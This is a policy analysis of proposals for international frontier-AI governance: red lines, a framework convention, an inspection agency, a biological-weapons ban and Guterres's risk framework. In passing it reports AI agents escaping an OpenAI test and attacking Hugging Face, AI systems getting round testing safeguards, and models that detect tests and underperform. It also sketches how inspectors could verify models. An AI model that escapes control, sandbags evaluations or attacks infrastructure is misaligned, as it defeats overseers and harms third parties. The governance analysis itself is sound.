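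The landmine ban still led its members to destroy more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped. The United States largely followed the ban for years without joining it, but in 2024 it sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Five European members that felt threatened by Russia left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26.

The UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to convene a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined or given up a warhead because of it.

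The Assembly could open negotiations on frontier AI in the same way, and no state could veto it. The treaty's effect would depend on which states joined. Most members of the landmine treaty had armies that could use mines, so they had something to give up, while members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be more like the nuclear ban, because few of its members would have a frontier developer to restrain.

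### Five proposals for frontier AI

The proposals differ in how much they ask of developers, and also in whose agreement they need.

| Proposal | Main backers | Who would adopt it | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| International red lines | Scientists, former politicians and campaigners | Governments, in a forum still to be chosen | The home governments of developers, for any limit on training |
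| Framework convention | Policy researchers | A conference that the Assembly convenes | Each state that joins, and again for each protocol |
| Inspection agency | Finland, Norway and about 30 other governments | States, through a new treaty | Every state that inspectors would visit |
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, or the Security Council | All the parties, or nine Council members with no veto |
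| Risk-management framework | António Guterres | Not settled; the Assembly could endorse it | No particular state's legally, but the United States' and China's in practice |

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses. Three research organisations in France and the United States led the campaign. The signatories included a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer, according to the campaign's press release.

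The campaign didn't endorse particular red lines, but the examples it gave, which CoinGeek lists, include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Most of these would restrict armies and governments. Only the last falls mainly on frontier developers, and its wording would need work because a lawyer could argue, for example, that OpenAI never released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The campaign asked for strong enforcement but left negotiators to decide how to check compliance.

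One objection is that diplomats can't write clear limits for a technology that changes every few months. The campaign replied that developers already write such limits in their own safety frameworks. That is a good reason to think clear limits can be written, but it doesn't show that they will last. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training.

The American government responded within days of the campaign's launch, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). With five weeks left before the campaign's deadline, governments do not appear to have agreed on general red lines or begun negotiating them. Volker Türk, the UN human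 rights chief, asked for red lines in September 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face explains his timing better than the campaign does.

### A framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, creates a conference of the parties, and leaves most detailed duties to later protocols. Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024. It might require nothing of developers at first. A later protocol could require the countries that join it to make their developers test models before release, but countries could join the convention without joining the protocol.

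In December 1990, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention. Governments adopted the convention in May 1992, and it came into force in March 1994. An AI convention would probably start with the same kind of checking as the climate convention, in which governments report on themselves and the other parties ask questions. Inspections would have to wait for a later protocol.

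UN debate is a slow route to binding rules, and the first treaty may require almost nothing of states. The 1985 ozone convention also required almost nothing, yet the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. By then the ozone negotiators had the American government's support, which AI negotiators lack.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a lighter alternative that needs no ratification. The Global Dialogue would produce a roadmap with an annex on a common way to test frontier models, shared categories of risk, and thresholds at which developers must disclose information. The first Dialogue ended without such a roadmap, but governments could take up the annex at the second, in May 2027.

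### An inspection agency

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the most ambitious proposal governments have backed so far. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they and other leaders warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards. They wanted developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

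The leaders also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The call had 22 signatories at its launch, but neither the United States nor China was among them. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

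The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency because its inspections are strictest in states without nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, those states must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and film it. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would need its fullest access in the two leading powers, because most of what it had to inspect would be there.

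The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, is a better model. Its inspectors visit private companies in both the United States and China. Companies can shield trade secrets if they can still show that they aren't making weapons, which is a fair reply to AI developers who fear that inspectors would pass their methods to a rival. But the American law Congress passed for these inspections in 1998 allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds, and he would surely want the same right over inspections of AI laboratories.

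In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) objects to putting so much in one institution. He calls the demands for testing and incident reporting essential, but would build expertise in many countries and connect it through common standards. His model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards and regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks. His plan would help countries that have no testers of their own. But internet engineers have an incentive to follow a common standard, because their networks won't connect otherwise. An AI developer can refuse access to evaluators without any technical loss, so someone would still have to compel it to let them in.

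Several company heads favour an American standards body instead. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one that the industry would fund and the US government would back, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the body's tests to deploy a model in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal. Exclusion from the American market is a real penalty, but Hassabis didn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A Chinese company that doesn't need American customers could ignore it.

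### What inspectors could check

Governments rarely accept binding limits on something valuable unless they can find out whether the other side is cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and releasing frontier models can be verified and independently audited. How far this is possible depends on the promise. An inspector might proceed like this:

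1. Find the computers. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could compare a state's declarations with chip sales, power records and satellite images.
2. Check what the computers did. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the developer's account.
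3. Test the model. Outside evaluators would look for dangerous skills and for attempts to escape control.
4. Confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint from a model's file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could compare fingerprints without copying the model.

The first step mostly uses existing methods. The second hasn't been demonstrated at the scale of a frontier training run. The third is weak because, as the Scientific Panel described in July, a model that detects a test may perform below its ability. The fourth shows only that two files are the same, and developers often update their models.

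None of these checks would reliably reveal an incident that a company had kept secret. To find one, inspectors would need company staff willing to talk, or access to monitoring records that the company couldn't edit. A promise to declare large data centres would therefore be much easier to verify than a promise to report every escaped agent.

*The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, argues that mistrust between Washington and Beijing strengthens the case for internationally verified standards, because the alternative is a race. The article is right about why verification would be valuable, but the same mistrust gives each government a reason to keep inspectors out, particularly out of companies that also work for the armed forces.

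### A narrow ban on biological weapons

Amodei's first request to the Security Council in September 2026 was for governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. Of the five ideas, this one already has the most agreement. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans states from making these weapons by any method.

The duty on developers would be new. To have a practical effect, a ban would have to require them to test whether a model gives serious help to someone trying to make a pathogen, to block that help in public products, and to protect the model from theft.

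States could add this to the convention's rules, or agree on a common reading of them, at its next review conference, due by the end of 2027. The parties normally decide by consensus. The Security Council could instead extend resolution 1540, which already requires states to pass laws to keep biological weapons from terrorists.

The Biological Weapons Convention also shows the danger of relying on promises without inspectors to check them. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Checking an AI model might be easier than searching a country for a hidden laboratory, because government testers could question the model directly. They would have to keep some questions secret, since a good test of weapons knowledge could itself contain dangerous information.

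Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The system would use AI to catch states that violate the convention, but it wouldn't restrict any AI model. Still, this is one of the few subjects on which his government has suggested that the UN could play a useful part.

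Biologists could object that weapons and vaccines require some of the same knowledge. Developers can partly address this by blocking a small number of dangerous procedures and giving verified researchers wider access. These safeguards don't work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove them. A serious ban would therefore have to stop developers from publishing a model that failed the test. Agreement would probably become difficult at this point, because China promotes open models and American companies publish some too.

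### Guterres's risk-management framework

The newest proposal came from Guterres on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He and the hosts ended the summit with a weaker call for states to "begin discussions", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

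Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, said the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he told Goldberg that countries would keep their own rules but share some features, such as common terms, comparable tests, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. For developers, the framework would mean independent checks of advanced models and reports of serious cross-border incidents, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

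Guterres hasn't said who the overseer would be or what right it would have to enter a company. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems, as it does in aviation and medicine, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But a framework that isn't a regulation gives no one the power to block an AI model the way national regulators can ground an aircraft or refuse to license a drug.

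That is the main objection to it, and Emmanuel Macron gave the best reply. Earlier in November he had gathered governments and companies behind the Paris Call for AI Security. Developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. In his message to Bridgetown, however, Macron argued that accepting the principles should be a condition of market access. If the European Union imposed that condition, a voluntary text could become a legal requirement for anyone who wanted European customers.

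Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants a laboratory to pay if its AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she wants buyers to have the right to switch off AI systems they have bought. A government could put both conditions into its own contracts without waiting for the UN. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but a developer would find it harder to refuse a clause that dozens of governments used.

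The timetable is tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and told reporters he would recommend the subject to his successor, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Gill lists three meetings in 2027 that could take it up: the Global Dialogue in May, a summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 in Manchester in December, which falls after Guterres's deadline. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, though the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts at the summit.

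### A strong treaty or a weak text with both powers

Supporters of binding rules may have to choose between a treaty that the United States and China stay out of and a weaker text that both accept. In the table, the treaty is assumed to require outside testing and incident reports, and the weaker text only to recommend them.

| | Developer in the United States | Developer in China |
|---|---|---|
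| Binding treaty without either country | Must pass tests to sell in member states; training at home is unaffected | The same for paid services; little effect on models that people download |
| Weaker text with both countries | No new duty until Congress or a state acts, but federal testers have a standard to cite | No new duty at first, but regulators could add the tests to existing approval rules |

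The treaty would be most useful if its members had large markets. A developer might test the model it sells to all its customers because making a separate version for Europe would cost too much. It might instead keep the product out of those markets, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld an AI model from the European Union over its regulations. The treaty still wouldn't cover a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped, because members would have no sale to block.

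For dangers that arise inside the laboratory, a weaker text that both home governments, China and the United States, accept could do more, but only if they acted on it. China could probably act faster. Its regulators already assess AI services before companies offer them to the public, though those checks mostly cover content. The American government could ask companies to follow the text voluntarily, as with the White House accord. But both governments might praise the text and do nothing, which would make it harder for other states to reopen the subject.

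States can combine the two approaches. A group with large markets could require tests now, while all UN members work on a common definition of a serious incident. If the two powers later accepted that definition, both systems could use the same incident reports.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster quickly produced a treaty on sharing information, but an agreement on reactor safety took years. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until Sweden had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a treaty that obliges states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and it came into force in October. The negotiators could move quickly because the IAEA had published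 voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, and because the treaty required states to share information but set no limits on reactors. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on them reviewing one another's reports.
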